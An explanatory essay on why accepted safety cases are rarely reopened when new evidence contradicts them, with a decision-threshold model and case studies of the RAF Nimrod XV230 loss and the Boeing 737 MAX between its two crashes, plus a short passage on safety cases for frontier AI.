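# Why accepted safety cases are slow to be reopened when new evidence contradicts them

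## What a safety case is and what changes when one is accepted

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In the United Kingdom, the organisations responsible for nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways and new military equipment must produce one before the system goes into service. The case is accepted when either a regulator or the organisation itself decides to rely on it and lets operation begin.

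A test, an accident or a few years of ordinary use may contradict something an accepted safety case depends on, but companies and regulators often leave the acceptance in place. Sometimes they are right to, because the new evidence is weak or a review would be expensive. When they should have reopened the case, the usual explanations are money already spent, reputation and legal exposure. How much these matter depends on what a safety case contains and what people do after accepting it.

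*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the use of safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, but places the conceptual groundwork in the 1990s, when researchers began to write down and inspect the argument itself.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* uses a buzzer in a train cab, which warns the driver about a signal at danger, to illustrate how a safety case can lose its support. The alarm is simple enough to build a small safety case around.

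The main claim might be that a driver who overlooks a red signal will still stop the train in time. Three smaller claims support it: the buzzer sounds whenever it should, a driver who hears it brakes at once, and the brakes can stop the train in the distance available. The evidence consists of workshop tests of the buzzer, simulator sessions with drivers, and braking trials. The argument is the reasoning for why the three smaller claims together establish the main one, and why the test results are relevant to them (braking trials on dry rails prove little about wet ones). There is also an assumption that drivers will keep paying attention to the buzzer for as long as the trains run, which nobody has tested and perhaps nobody has written down.

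Now suppose the buzzer sounds more often than it needs to, and drivers get used to it and cancel it by reflex. The buzzer and brakes still work and the test records are still accurate, but the main claim is no longer supported. Evidence of this habit is a challenge, meaning new information that contradicts a requirement, an assumption or a piece of evidence on which the case rests. It would be easy to miss because no equipment has failed. Kelly and McDermid, who drew on discussions with Rolls-Royce safety engineers, found that many existing cases leave their assumptions implicit, so working out what a change affects takes a lot of investigation.

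Real cases have the same parts, but many more of them. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, defines a claim as a statement that can be shown to be true or false with appropriate confidence, and says a satisfactory case contains no false claims. One of its examples of a main claim is that a reactor can safely be restarted with its graphite in its current condition and run for a stated number of years. A key claim like this usually needs several separate lines of support, such as calculations, experiments and operating experience. The case must also show that the operator has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable. This means the operator can reject a further safety measure only if it would achieve less than the chosen one or if its cost would be grossly out of proportion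 to the benefit.

The UK Ministry of Defence's procedure, ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report. The safety case is the whole argument and all its evidence, which keeps growing, and nobody can approve it. People sign the safety case report, which summarises the position at one moment. Acceptance therefore applies to the position at that moment, while the system and the knowledge about it keep changing.

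### Who writes a case and who accepts it

The dutyholder is the organisation legally or formally responsible for a system and its safety case. In British nuclear licensing this is normally the company that holds the site licence. It may hire others to draft the case, but it remains responsible for the case's adequacy, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the managers who run a facility to own and understand its safety case. Acceptance happens in stages. A new power station needs a case for its design, another before construction, others for commissioning (often first without radioactive material and then with it), one for operation and one for decommissioning. The licensee agrees with the regulator beforehand which submission will support which permission. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists consents, approvals, agreements, directions and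 specifications among the regulator's instruments.

The operator of an offshore production platform in British waters may not start operating until the regulator has accepted its safety case, which it must normally submit at least six months before it plans to start. The owner of a mobile drilling rig has a similar duty, with a lead time of three months.

In British defence, the customer is responsible for much of the acceptance process. A contractor often develops and maintains the safety case, but the ministry's project team owns it. A safety committee reviews each report, along with any independent auditor the project has. A project team member with formally delegated responsibility for safety then accepts the risks by signing the report. The operating side, usually a front-line command, decides whether to use equipment whose case falls short. Some systems also need approval from regulators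 inside the ministry, who can later withdraw it. These arrangements apply to defence equipment in general, and military aircraft are covered by broadly the same approach.

A civil airliner has no single document called a safety case. In the United States, the applicant for a type certificate, the approval of a design, must show that the design complies with all applicable requirements and certify that it has done so, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own findings before it issues the certificate. These compliance findings play the role of a safety case. An offshore operator has to reason from the hazards of its own platform to its own safeguards, whereas an aircraft maker mostly shows that its design meets existing rules. Those rules rest on the reasoning that an aircraft which meets them is safe enough. New evidence can therefore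 count against either the finding that a design complies or the rule itself. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a Lauda Air airliner whose thrust reverser deployed in flight. Regulators then added a requirement about inadvertent deployment, and a design that had complied until then had another requirement to meet.

### What acceptance changes

The most visible change is that operation begins. The content of the case also becomes a set of instructions. An offshore dutyholder must follow the procedures that its current case describes, and the limits in a nuclear case become operating rules that staff train on and follow.

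Much of the money is committed before that, at the intermediate acceptances. The nuclear regulator describes the pre-construction case as marking the stage at which a paper design starts to become physical reality. The licensee normally freezes the design there and puts any later change through formal control. The Ministry of Defence likewise wants a safety case report before it commits to production. A flaw that would have required some redrawing in the design office may afterwards require rebuilding a structure or modifying a fleet. The cost of that work is a real future expense, which is different from reluctance to write off money already spent, though the two can look alike from outside.

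Other people then rely on the decision. Manufacturers may produce new aircraft under a type certificate only if they hold it or have a licence from its holder, so a whole production line depends on one approval. On a nuclear site, the case for one building may assume that another building supplies its electricity or ventilation. The case for a weapon has to fit into the case for the ship that carries it. Senior managers use the conclusions to make decisions without rereading the analysis, which is partly what the conclusions are for. By the time someone challenges the case, many people who had no part in the original argument have an interest in the answer.

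Less visibly, the burden of argument moves. An applicant for a type certificate must show compliance, and the FAA can refuse the certificate without proving the design dangerous. Once the certificate exists, the FAA can impose a correction through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, limit or repair. The eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), from the online edition of the US federal rules, says the FAA issues a directive when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. On its face, doubt about the original showing of compliance does not meet this standard, because someone has to establish that there is danger.

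Much of the information for such a finding comes from the manufacturer. Under the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the holder of a type certificate must report certain events to the FAA, including engine failures, brake failures and malfunctions that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. The holder must report within 24 hours of determining that a reportable failure occurred, but need not report failures it determines were caused by improper maintenance or use. Both provisions make administrative sense, since the FAA could do little with a stream of unexamined complaints, but they also mean that the company whose design is in question interprets the evidence first.

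Under British offshore law, acceptance shifts the burden only partly onto the regulator. The regulator can order a dutyholder to revise an accepted case, but must explain why it believes each revision is necessary and allow at least 28 days. If it rejects the revision, it may suspend the case, which stops operation, and must again give reasons. The dutyholder can appeal, but the decision stays in force during the appeal. The regulator can also prohibit operation, without waiting for proof, if it believes the proposed safeguards against a major accident are insufficient.

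On paper, British defence keeps safety cases open to challenge after they are accepted. ASEMS Online tells project teams to keep challenging the evidence and arguments throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute them". If evidence undermines an argument they had accepted, they should question the validity of the whole case and reassess the system, and may have to take it out of service. The nuclear regulator warns its inspectors that safety cases commonly have an underlying assumption of safety, with expert judgement that nearly always favours the claim. It prefers the adage "assume it's unsafe until proven safe".

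It is hard to say in general how much deference an accepted safety case deserves. It has survived some scrutiny, unlike a new objection. But Habli and colleagues found very little serious research into whether safety cases improve safety more than the same effort spent on something else would. They attribute this partly to the shortage of published cases and controlled studies, and they do not conclude that the method fails. Still, acceptance shows only that an argument persuaded competent people at a certain date, and it does not measure the risk.

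### Why almost every case needs revision

Organisations usually write the safety case before the system first runs, so it rests on estimates of how equipment and people will behave. Kelly and McDermid argue that this makes it "almost inevitable" that the case will need updating, even if neither the system nor the rules change.

The gap can be large. Suppose a case claims at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the equipment has completed 1,000 hours of trials without any. If failures occur at a constant rate, the trials are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a rate as high as one failure about every 330 hours. Engineers close the gap with component data, analysis and judgement. This is reasonable and often the only way to do it, but the first years of service may prove them wrong. Circumstances also change. Owners want to run a plant beyond its planned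 life, as happened with Britain's Magnox reactors, or operators gain experience and change their habits, as the train drivers did.

A few rules state the prediction as a number and require someone to check it. Makers of twin-engine airliners approved for flights far from a diversion airport must report, generally monthly, how often engines shut down in flight across the world fleet. For approvals of up to 180 minutes' flying time from an airport, the eCFR sets a limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one per 50,000 engine-hours, as a twelve-month rolling average.

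More often the duty is general. British nuclear site licences require an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety (condition 23), and arrangements for producing cases (condition 14) and for periodically reviewing and reassessing them (condition 15). According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *LC 15*, condition 15 is meant to ensure that the plant remains adequately safe throughout its declared lifetime and that its safety cases stay up to date. The regulator wants a case to be a set of "living documents" that takes in research findings, modifications and incidents, including incidents at other sites and in other industries. Offshore dutyholders must review a case at fixed intervals and also revise it when appropriate. Britain's 1994 railway regulations similarly required revision "whenever it is appropriate".

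Accepted cases in these industries are not meant to be final. The weak point is the word "appropriate", because the dutyholder usually decides when a revision is appropriate, and it also pays for the work and bears the consequences if the answer is unwelcome. Nothing obliges it to notice an assumption it never recorded. The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, and 14 servicemen died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review, concluded that safety cases tended to sit on shelves once written. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors that operators at RAF Kinloss had not known the original Nimrod safety case existed, and that the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a site of the contractor BAE Systems.

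### Safety cases and risk reports for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have taken up the method in the last few years. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a surge of interest since 2024, when the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks. In an inability case, the developer argues that releasing a model adds little risk of, say, a serious cyberattack, because tests indicate that the model cannot carry one out. In a control case, the developer argues that the safeguards around a model would prevent disaster even if the model worked against them. A risk report, which is a developer's published argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose, serves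 much the same purpose as a safety case.

Feakins and colleagues, whose backgrounds are in safety engineering and law, object that most of this work justifies releasing a model after it has been built. The developer looks for problems, finds none, and counts the model as safe, whereas approval of an aircraft engine rests on years of design decisions as well as tests. If they are right, an AI safety case relies unusually heavily on a single round of testing, and later findings can undercut it quickly. AI also differs from nuclear and offshore practice in that the developer usually accepts its own case, sometimes with outside review. The same company writes the argument, judges it, and sells the product on the basis of it, and in most cases it also decides whether later evidence is serious enough to reexamine the argument.

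## When new evidence should reopen a case, and when failing to do so is lock-in

Deciding whether new evidence should reopen a safety case requires knowing which parts of the case it undermines and whether a fresh examination is worth the cost. Reopening a case means re-examining whether its accepted conclusion still follows, with a real possibility that permission to operate will change. A review that can only confirm the old conclusion doesn't count, even if it looks thorough. Safety engineers have a procedure for tracing which parts of a case are affected, but they mostly rely on judgement to decide whether re-examining it is worthwhile. Some simple arithmetic shows what that judgement depends on, and why a company's decision can differ from the one that would be best for everybody.

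### Tracing what a challenge damages

Kelly and McDermid set out five steps, grouped into a damage phase and a recovery phase. First, people have to recognise that something in the world no longer matches the safety case. Kelly and McDermid want operators to collect service data routinely for this purpose and to have a reporting system that tracks each incident through to a correction.

The engineers then identify which part of the argument the challenge contradicts. It may be a requirement, a piece of evidence or part of the context, meaning the assumptions and operating limits within which the claims hold. This turns a vague worry into something they can follow up. For example, if they restate a complaint that train drivers are getting careless as a concern that drivers may no longer brake when they hear the buzzer, they know which claim is in doubt.

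After that they trace the effects. Kelly and McDermid draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, where lines connect each claim to the claims and evidence beneath it. When a piece of evidence fails, the claim it supports and every claim above that one are in doubt. A changed assumption also casts doubt on all the claims below the point where it enters the argument, because they depend on it too. The tracing is meant to pick out everything the change might affect, and a safety engineer then decides which items need investigation. Kelly and McDermid advise the engineer to write down the reasons for each alteration and for each decision that a change has no impact.

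The last two steps are choosing a repair and carrying it out. The engineers may look for more evidence, restrict the conditions of use, change the design or even weaken the requirement. They rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim down until every claim is connected to evidence again. If a repair undermines the argument elsewhere, which it may, they repeat the process.

Kelly and McDermid give the example of a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The main claim in its safety case is that it responds in under five seconds. An analysis of the program code put the slowest possible response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. After the case is accepted, somebody discovers a flaw in the software tool that performed the analysis. This undermines the 2.7-second figure but not the test result, which is still well under five seconds. The engineers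 could accept a weaker argument, save the correction for a later batch of changes, or rerun the analysis on a corrected tool, which Kelly and McDermid think is probably the most effective option. If the new answer were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would update that figure and the main claim would stand. Running the reactor in the meantime seems defensible, although the tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to test, so the real margin may be smaller than it looks.

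This procedure can fail even when everyone is honest. A small change in operators' behaviour can look harmless, as with the train buzzer. Indirect effects are even harder to spot. For example, a study of how components fail may supply the numbers for a fault tree (a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident), which may in turn support a claim in another volume. That connection is easy to overlook in a case written as ordinary text. Kelly and McDermid concede that their own diagrams omit links between pieces of evidence, so engineers have to work those out separately. Two competent engineers can therefore respond to the same challenge in ways that range from changing nothing to rewriting the whole case, and if neither records why, nobody can later tell who was right.

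In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) warned nuclear engineers that the diagrams' notation can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its users start from the goal of showing that the system is safe. The repair steps have a similar weakness, because their purpose is to make the argument support its claims again. Kelly and McDermid leave the choice of repair to judgement in each case and give no rule for how doubtful a claim must become before the operator should pay for a reopening.

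### When reopening is worth its cost

Suppose a company runs a fleet of machines, each with a safety valve. Under the accepted safety case, a valve fails dangerously once in 10 million hours on average. When the fleet entered service, the assessors were 95 per cent sure of this rate and gave a 5 per cent probability to a rate of one in 100,000 hours, a hundred times worse. After the fleet has run for a total of 200,000 hours, one valve fails.

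At the claimed rate, 200,000 hours should produce 0.02 failures on average, and the chance of exactly one is about 2 per cent. At the worse rate, the average is two failures, and the chance of exactly one is about 27 per cent. The failure is nearly 14 times as likely if the case is wrong as if it is right. Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability, multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. The odds that the case is wrong rise from 1:19 to about 13.8:19, a probability of about 42 per cent.

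So the case is still more likely right than wrong. But suppose that reopening it costs 20 million, and that if the case is wrong, reopening avoids an expected loss of 200 million, after paying for the remedy. Call the probability that the case is wrong *p*, the cost of reopening *C* and the avoidable loss *L*. Leaving the case closed costs *p* × *L* on average, so reopening is worth it when

*p* > *C* / *L* = 20 / 200 = 10 per cent.

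The reopening threshold is the probability that the case is wrong above which reopening it is worth the cost. At 42 per cent, the company should reopen the case, because it would spend 20 million to avoid an average loss of 84 million. Before the valve failed, the same 20 million would have avoided an average loss of only 10 million, so the company was right to leave the case alone.

The decision depends a good deal on the initial 5 per cent. Assessors who had started at 1 per cent would now be at 12 per cent, just enough to reopen the case. Those who had started at half a per cent would be between 6 and 7 per cent, and could reasonably leave it closed. Two people may agree entirely about what happened to the valve and still disagree about reopening, because they had different opinions of the original case.

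### Why a company's own threshold can be higher

The company may not bear the whole loss. Suppose half of it falls on customers, neighbours and public services, and reopening the case would cost the company a further 60 million in lost orders, lawsuits and legal advice. The private threshold is calculated in the same way, but counts only the costs and losses that fall on the decision-maker. The company would pay 20 + 60 = 80 million to avoid a loss of 100 million, so its threshold is 80 per cent. Because 42 per cent is below that threshold, the company leaves the case shut.

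| What the decision-maker counts | Cost of reopening (millions) | Loss avoided if the case is wrong (millions) | Threshold | Decision at 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The review and the whole loss | 20 | 200 | 10% | Reopen |
| The review and half the loss | 20 | 100 | 20% | Reopen |
| The review, 60 million of reputational and legal cost, and the whole loss | 80 | 200 | 40% | Reopen, narrowly |
| The review, 60 million of reputational and legal cost, and half the loss | 80 | 100 | 80% | Leave closed |

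With these numbers, the company leaves the case closed only because it both faces the extra 60 million and escapes half the loss. If just one of these departures from the full calculation applied, it would reopen the case. Its engineers and directors can read the evidence correctly, agree on 42 per cent, and still leave the case closed.

If the company bore only a quarter of the loss, the threshold would be 160 per cent, so even certainty would not be enough to reopen the case. But the prospect of an accident that would ruin the company can lower the private threshold. At 42 per cent, the company in the example would reopen the case if it expected to bear about 190 million of the loss. Reputation and legal exposure can therefore raise or lower the threshold, depending on whether the company is more afraid of the review or of the accident.

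The formula does not include money already spent. Suppose the company has spent 500 million developing the machines. That money is gone whether or not the company reopens the case, so it cancels out of the comparison. The future cost of rebuilding the machines does belong in the calculation. If past spending does keep cases closed, it may be because people who have invested heavily persuade themselves that the chance of error is 5 per cent rather than 42. Or they may feel bound by the earlier decision and treat a reversal as a loss in itself, a tendency that psychologists have studied in experiments.

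The model is crude. It allows only two possible failure rates and assumes the review is infallible. If a review would find a real fault only half the time, the 10 per cent threshold doubles to 20 per cent. The company's extra 60 million might also arise only if the review confirmed the fault, in which case its private threshold would be 50 per cent rather than 80, still too high for it to reopen the case. The model also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although a manager who signed the original case may have more to lose from a review than the company does.

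The formula also covers only a single decision, but in practice the company can wait for more evidence. Another 200,000 hours without a failure would bring the probability down to about 9 per cent, just below the threshold for reopening. This makes waiting attractive, but if the worse rate is the true one, the chance of at least one more failure in those hours is about 86 per cent, and the people using the machines would bear that risk.

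Assigning a monetary value to injuries and deaths is also contentious. If the British rule about costs grossly out of proportion to benefits were applied to reopening, it would give losses extra weight and push the threshold below 10 per cent. Above all, the calculation can only start once somebody has recognised that the valve failure challenges the case, which is often the hardest part.

### What counts as lock-in

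Lock-in means leaving an accepted case closed although the evidence, fairly weighed, puts the probability of error above the reopening threshold. That threshold must be the one for everyone affected, not just the company's private one. The people with the power to reopen the case must have had evidence they could recognise as bearing on it, and must have kept its conclusion either without a review or after one that could not have changed the permission.

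"Fairly weighed" means weighed by someone competent who has no stake in the answer, using what was known at the time. A later accident therefore does not prove lock-in. If a company's threshold for reopening a case is a 10 per cent chance that the case is wrong, it is correct to leave a case closed at 5 per cent, even though one such case in twenty will be wrong. Lock-in can occur in good faith, when people believe that the evidence is weak but a fair reader would find it strong.

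When the evidence falls short of the threshold, leaving the case alone is justified stability. The reactor computer is probably an example, at least while engineers rerun the analysis. An interim measure can also justify waiting. This is a temporary restriction, warning or procedure that lets operation continue until a permanent remedy is ready. If the company with the faulty valve could run its machines at reduced pressure and cut the avoidable loss from 200 million to 40 million, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent, and at 42 per cent the company could wait. This only works if the restriction reduces the loss that much, and an operator may be tempted to overestimate the reduction.

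If train drivers cancel a warning buzzer by reflex and nobody connects the habit with the safety case, the challenge to the case goes unnoticed. No one has declined to reopen the case, and the remedy is better monitoring. Concealment occurs when someone understands the evidence but keeps it from the people who could act on it. It can overlap with lock-in, as when a company accepts its own safety case, learns that the case is probably wrong and hides this from its regulator.

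A safety case that was poor from the start is harder to classify. If the evidence never supported the conclusion, the mistake was to accept it, and later events may add little. Such a case can still turn into lock-in once people who could reopen it see the gap and leave it there. Mistaken acceptance and lock-in are worth separating because a stricter review before acceptance would help with the first, while lock-in depends on what happens afterwards.

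### The Nimrod lost in 2006

The loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 is the best-known failure of a British safety case, but not all of it was lock-in. The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. Its original design included a cross-feed duct. JPT's *Risk management* explains that this duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. The manufacturers added a cooling system fed by hot air in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. After these changes, fuel could touch pipes at about 400 degrees, in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system.

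On 2 September 2006, XV230 took on fuel from a tanker over Afghanistan and caught fire within minutes. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, gives the most likely cause as fuel overflowing during refuelling and igniting on the hot duct. He concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper care would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

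That safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, which Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's project team carried out the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was among these hazards. The project team later rated it "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion there "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

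This is mostly an example of a safety case that was poor from the start. When the project team signed the safety case, the evidence needed to show that the fire risk was under control did not exist. Haddon-Cave also found that BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose at handover meetings in 2004 how many hazards it had left open. BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for the failings in its safety review and apologised. But concealment explains only part of the failure, because the project team had BAE Systems' reports and failed to read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them.

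The ministry had allowed Nimrods to fly since 1969, before the safety case existed, and Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Years without a disaster are some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than they seem when disasters are rare. A fault that destroyed one aircraft in every 40 years of the fleet's service, on average, would leave a 30-year record clean nearly half the time. The record also covered different conditions. The fleet flew without the permanent refuelling equipment for its first two decades, and from the late 1990s it flew much more intensively, with older airframes.

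The record also contained warnings. Haddon-Cave described a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that people came to regard as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance in her study of the Challenger space shuttle. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* notes that people can even treat poor service experience as evidence that a system is robust. If they count fires rather than leaks, a leak that causes no fire counts as a success. The RAF also confirmed to FlightGlobal that flight testing had identified the risk of fuel reaching an exposed hot pipe.

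In 1998, a team reviewing the fleet's airworthiness raised a broader concern about overstretched staff and shrinking resources. In his chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave quotes meeting notes in which these warnings were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". The warnings contained nothing specific about hot ducts, so they could not by themselves have shown that H73 was dangerous, but they were evidence against the assumption that maintenance would keep an ageing fleet safe.

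This older acceptance was probably only partly locked in before 2004. Nobody monitored trends in the leaks or analysed past duct failures, so it is not clear that anyone with authority ever considered the leaks and the hot duct together. That looks more like an unnoticed challenge than lock-in. But the ministry commissioned a safety case to find such hazards, and the people involved treated it largely as paperwork because they already believed the aircraft was safe. The safety case could have reopened the 1969 decision but did not, because hardly anyone expected it to change whether or how the aircraft flew.

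The strongest evidence of lock-in comes from another Nimrod, XV227. On 22 November 2004, a check after a flight found that corrosion had ruptured a duct feeding the cooling system. According to a newspaper report copied into *Nimrod Information*, a thread on an aviation forum, the escaping air had damaged seals around the fuel tanks and the crew had received no warning. The unit's inquiry recommended new ducts for the whole fleet, a maintenance policy for them and a system to warn crews of leaks. The rupture happened before the safety case was finished in March 2005, so it should have affected the decision to accept the case. Yet Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that nobody considered what the incident meant for the Nimrod safety case. For almost 18 months after the case was complete, the same evidence contradicted its accepted conclusion.

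In a written answer to Parliament in June 2007, reposted by a forum user (Da4orce (2007), in *Nimrod Information*), the minister Adam Ingram said that the ministry had responded to the incident by replacing all the ducts of that type and changing the crews' instructions. But it had rejected the leak warning system. It called the rupture an isolated incident, pointed to 25 previous years without a fault, expected the new ducts to outlast the fleet, and judged the system impracticable to fit before the aircraft retired.

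Replacing corroded parts was a reasonable response to corrosion, but the rest of the reasoning is weaker. The ministry mentioned that this was the only part of the system where a leak would have gone undetected, which seems a reason for more concern about it. The inquiry had also named a second duct without a leak warning, where it passed through the bomb bay, according to an extract posted by Tappers Dad in *Nimrod Information*. Ingram's answer gives no date for the rejection, and the newspaper placed the recommendation in 2006, so the ministry may have decided after XV230 was lost. The rejection therefore shows how officials reasoned about the incident, but it cannot prove that they refused a remedy in time to prevent the crash.

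The case for lock-in therefore has to rest on what the ministry knew by the spring of 2005. It knew that a hot duct had failed and damaged parts of the fuel system without the crew noticing. It had a hazard log that covered fire from such ducts, and reports in which BAE Systems had left that hazard open. Re-examining one compartment would have cost less than the £400,000 spent on the whole safety case. Even at £400,000, if an error in the safety case carried an expected loss of £40 million (an illustrative figure), a review would have been worthwhile once the probability of error exceeded 1 per cent. It is hard to see how a fair reader could have put the probability below that.

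The evidence from XV227 justified reopening the safety case because it undermined the accepted rating of H73. Fuel and a source of ignition shared the same compartment, whichever escaped first. This holds even though a ruptured duct probably did not destroy XV230. Haddon-Cave considered an overflow during refuelling much more likely, and the warning system that the inquiry wanted might not have saved the aircraft. The period from March 2005 to September 2006 is the part of the Nimrod story that best fits the term lock-in, although some of the officials responsible may never have connected XV227 with the safety case.

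Haddon-Cave puts more weight on confidence in the aircraft and on distraction than on money already spent on the safety case or fear of admitting a mistake. His review gives little sign that either of the latter kept the case closed. The ministry's logistics organisation had a target of cutting its costs by 20 per cent in five years, and the project team was also supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. A former senior officer told him that by 2004 control of the budget had replaced airworthiness as the way to get promoted. Under that kind of pressure, a case can stay closed even if nobody is defending it. Re-examining a case takes time, so a busy team will privately require stronger evidence before reopening one.

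After the crash, the coroner called for the fleet to be grounded until certain repairs were complete, and the ministry refused. This refusal was probably not another case of lock-in. AVweb's *Coroner* reports that the ministry had stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air, stopped using the very hot air systems and increased maintenance. Those interim measures dealt with the most likely source of fuel and the source of ignition. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood the legal test for reducing risk. He had been told to issue an interim report if he found anything that affected the fleet's immediate airworthiness, and in nearly two years he did not find one necessary.

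## How contradicting evidence is explained away: the Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Engineers at both Boeing and the regulator identified the faulty system within days, whereas the officials responsible for the Nimrod may never have connected the ruptured duct with the safety case. The MAX still kept flying for more than four months, until Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

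*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, is the fullest account of the months between the two crashes. It harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, so the dated letters and slides it quotes are better evidence than its commentary.

### MCAS and the pilots who were supposed to correct it

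The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they make its nose more likely to pitch up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is already high. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (Sterman and Quinn, 2023) describes the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) as software meant to prevent this by automatically pushing the nose down. MCAS moved the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so a single false reading could push the nose down in ordinary flight.

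*The Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), the record of a December 2019 hearing, includes slides from Boeing's internal safety review board that show what a pilot then had to deal with. Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which takes about nine seconds. The pilot could reverse the movement with a thumb switch, but if the sensor still read high, MCAS started again five seconds later. If the pilot did not fully undo each cycle, the stabiliser could end up so far out of position that pulling back on the control column no longer raised the nose. To stop the cycle permanently, the pilot had to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches.

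When the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 as a derivative of an older aircraft, it accepted the premise that pilots would recognise and counter an MCAS failure. Pilots already trained for a "runaway stabiliser", one that moves without a command, and FAA guidance allowed four seconds for a pilot to recognise this and react. In a safety case, the premise would be an assumption supporting the claim that an MCAS failure would not destroy the aircraft. Boeing thought one sensor was enough because it treated the crew as the backup.

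The assumption had served Boeing well for decades, but MCAS changed the conditions behind it. On earlier Boeing airliners, a pilot could stop a runaway just by pulling back on the column. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), by a former Boeing engineer, explains that MCAS overrode this cutoff, so the natural reaction no longer worked. A false sensor reading could also set off a stall warning that shook the column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS. Boeing, which was committed to sparing airlines the cost of simulator training, had asked the FAA for permission to remove it from the flight manual, and the FAA had agreed.

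Boeing also had a test result that contradicted the assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

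### From the first crash to the grounding

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin directing crews to the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure. The next day, the FAA warned in an emergency airworthiness directive that one false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down commands and possibly a crash. It told crews to use the same procedure.

Neither document named MCAS, and the FAA had deleted the name from its draft. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency in August 2019, later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. That worry is sensible for a checklist, but it is a weak reason for not explaining the system to pilots on the ground. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, objected that the directive listed many symptoms without helping pilots tell an MCAS failure from other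 problems, and that it required no training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information.

Jacobsen (2024), an FAA engineer at the time, told a US Senate committee that it was "immediately obvious" from the Lion Air flight data that the aircraft had a serious design flaw. He first guessed that the cause was a software error, and was shocked to learn a few days later that Boeing had designed the system to use one sensor.

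Boeing's safety review board reached a similar view on 15 November. It classified the problem as a safety issue affecting the whole aircraft, replacing a 6 November decision that had put it in a catch-all category. The board reasoned that an "inappropriate" crew response to a sensor error could cause the loss of an aircraft more often than once in a billion flights. So 17 days after the crash, both the manufacturer and the regulator had formally recognised a danger, though Boeing still described it in terms of what the pilots might do.

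Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union on 27 November. They called MCAS "a little bit of software" and predicted a fix in perhaps six weeks. One said that the software and the trained pilot were both "part of the system", and that Boeing had certified the aircraft on that basis. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots had not even known MCAS was on the aircraft.

On 3 December, FAA staff finished a forecast of how many MAX aircraft would crash if Boeing did not change MCAS. An internal review board considered the forecast on 11 December. On its form, the board described the fleet risk as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines could install the new software. At the time, the FAA expected the fix by July 2019.

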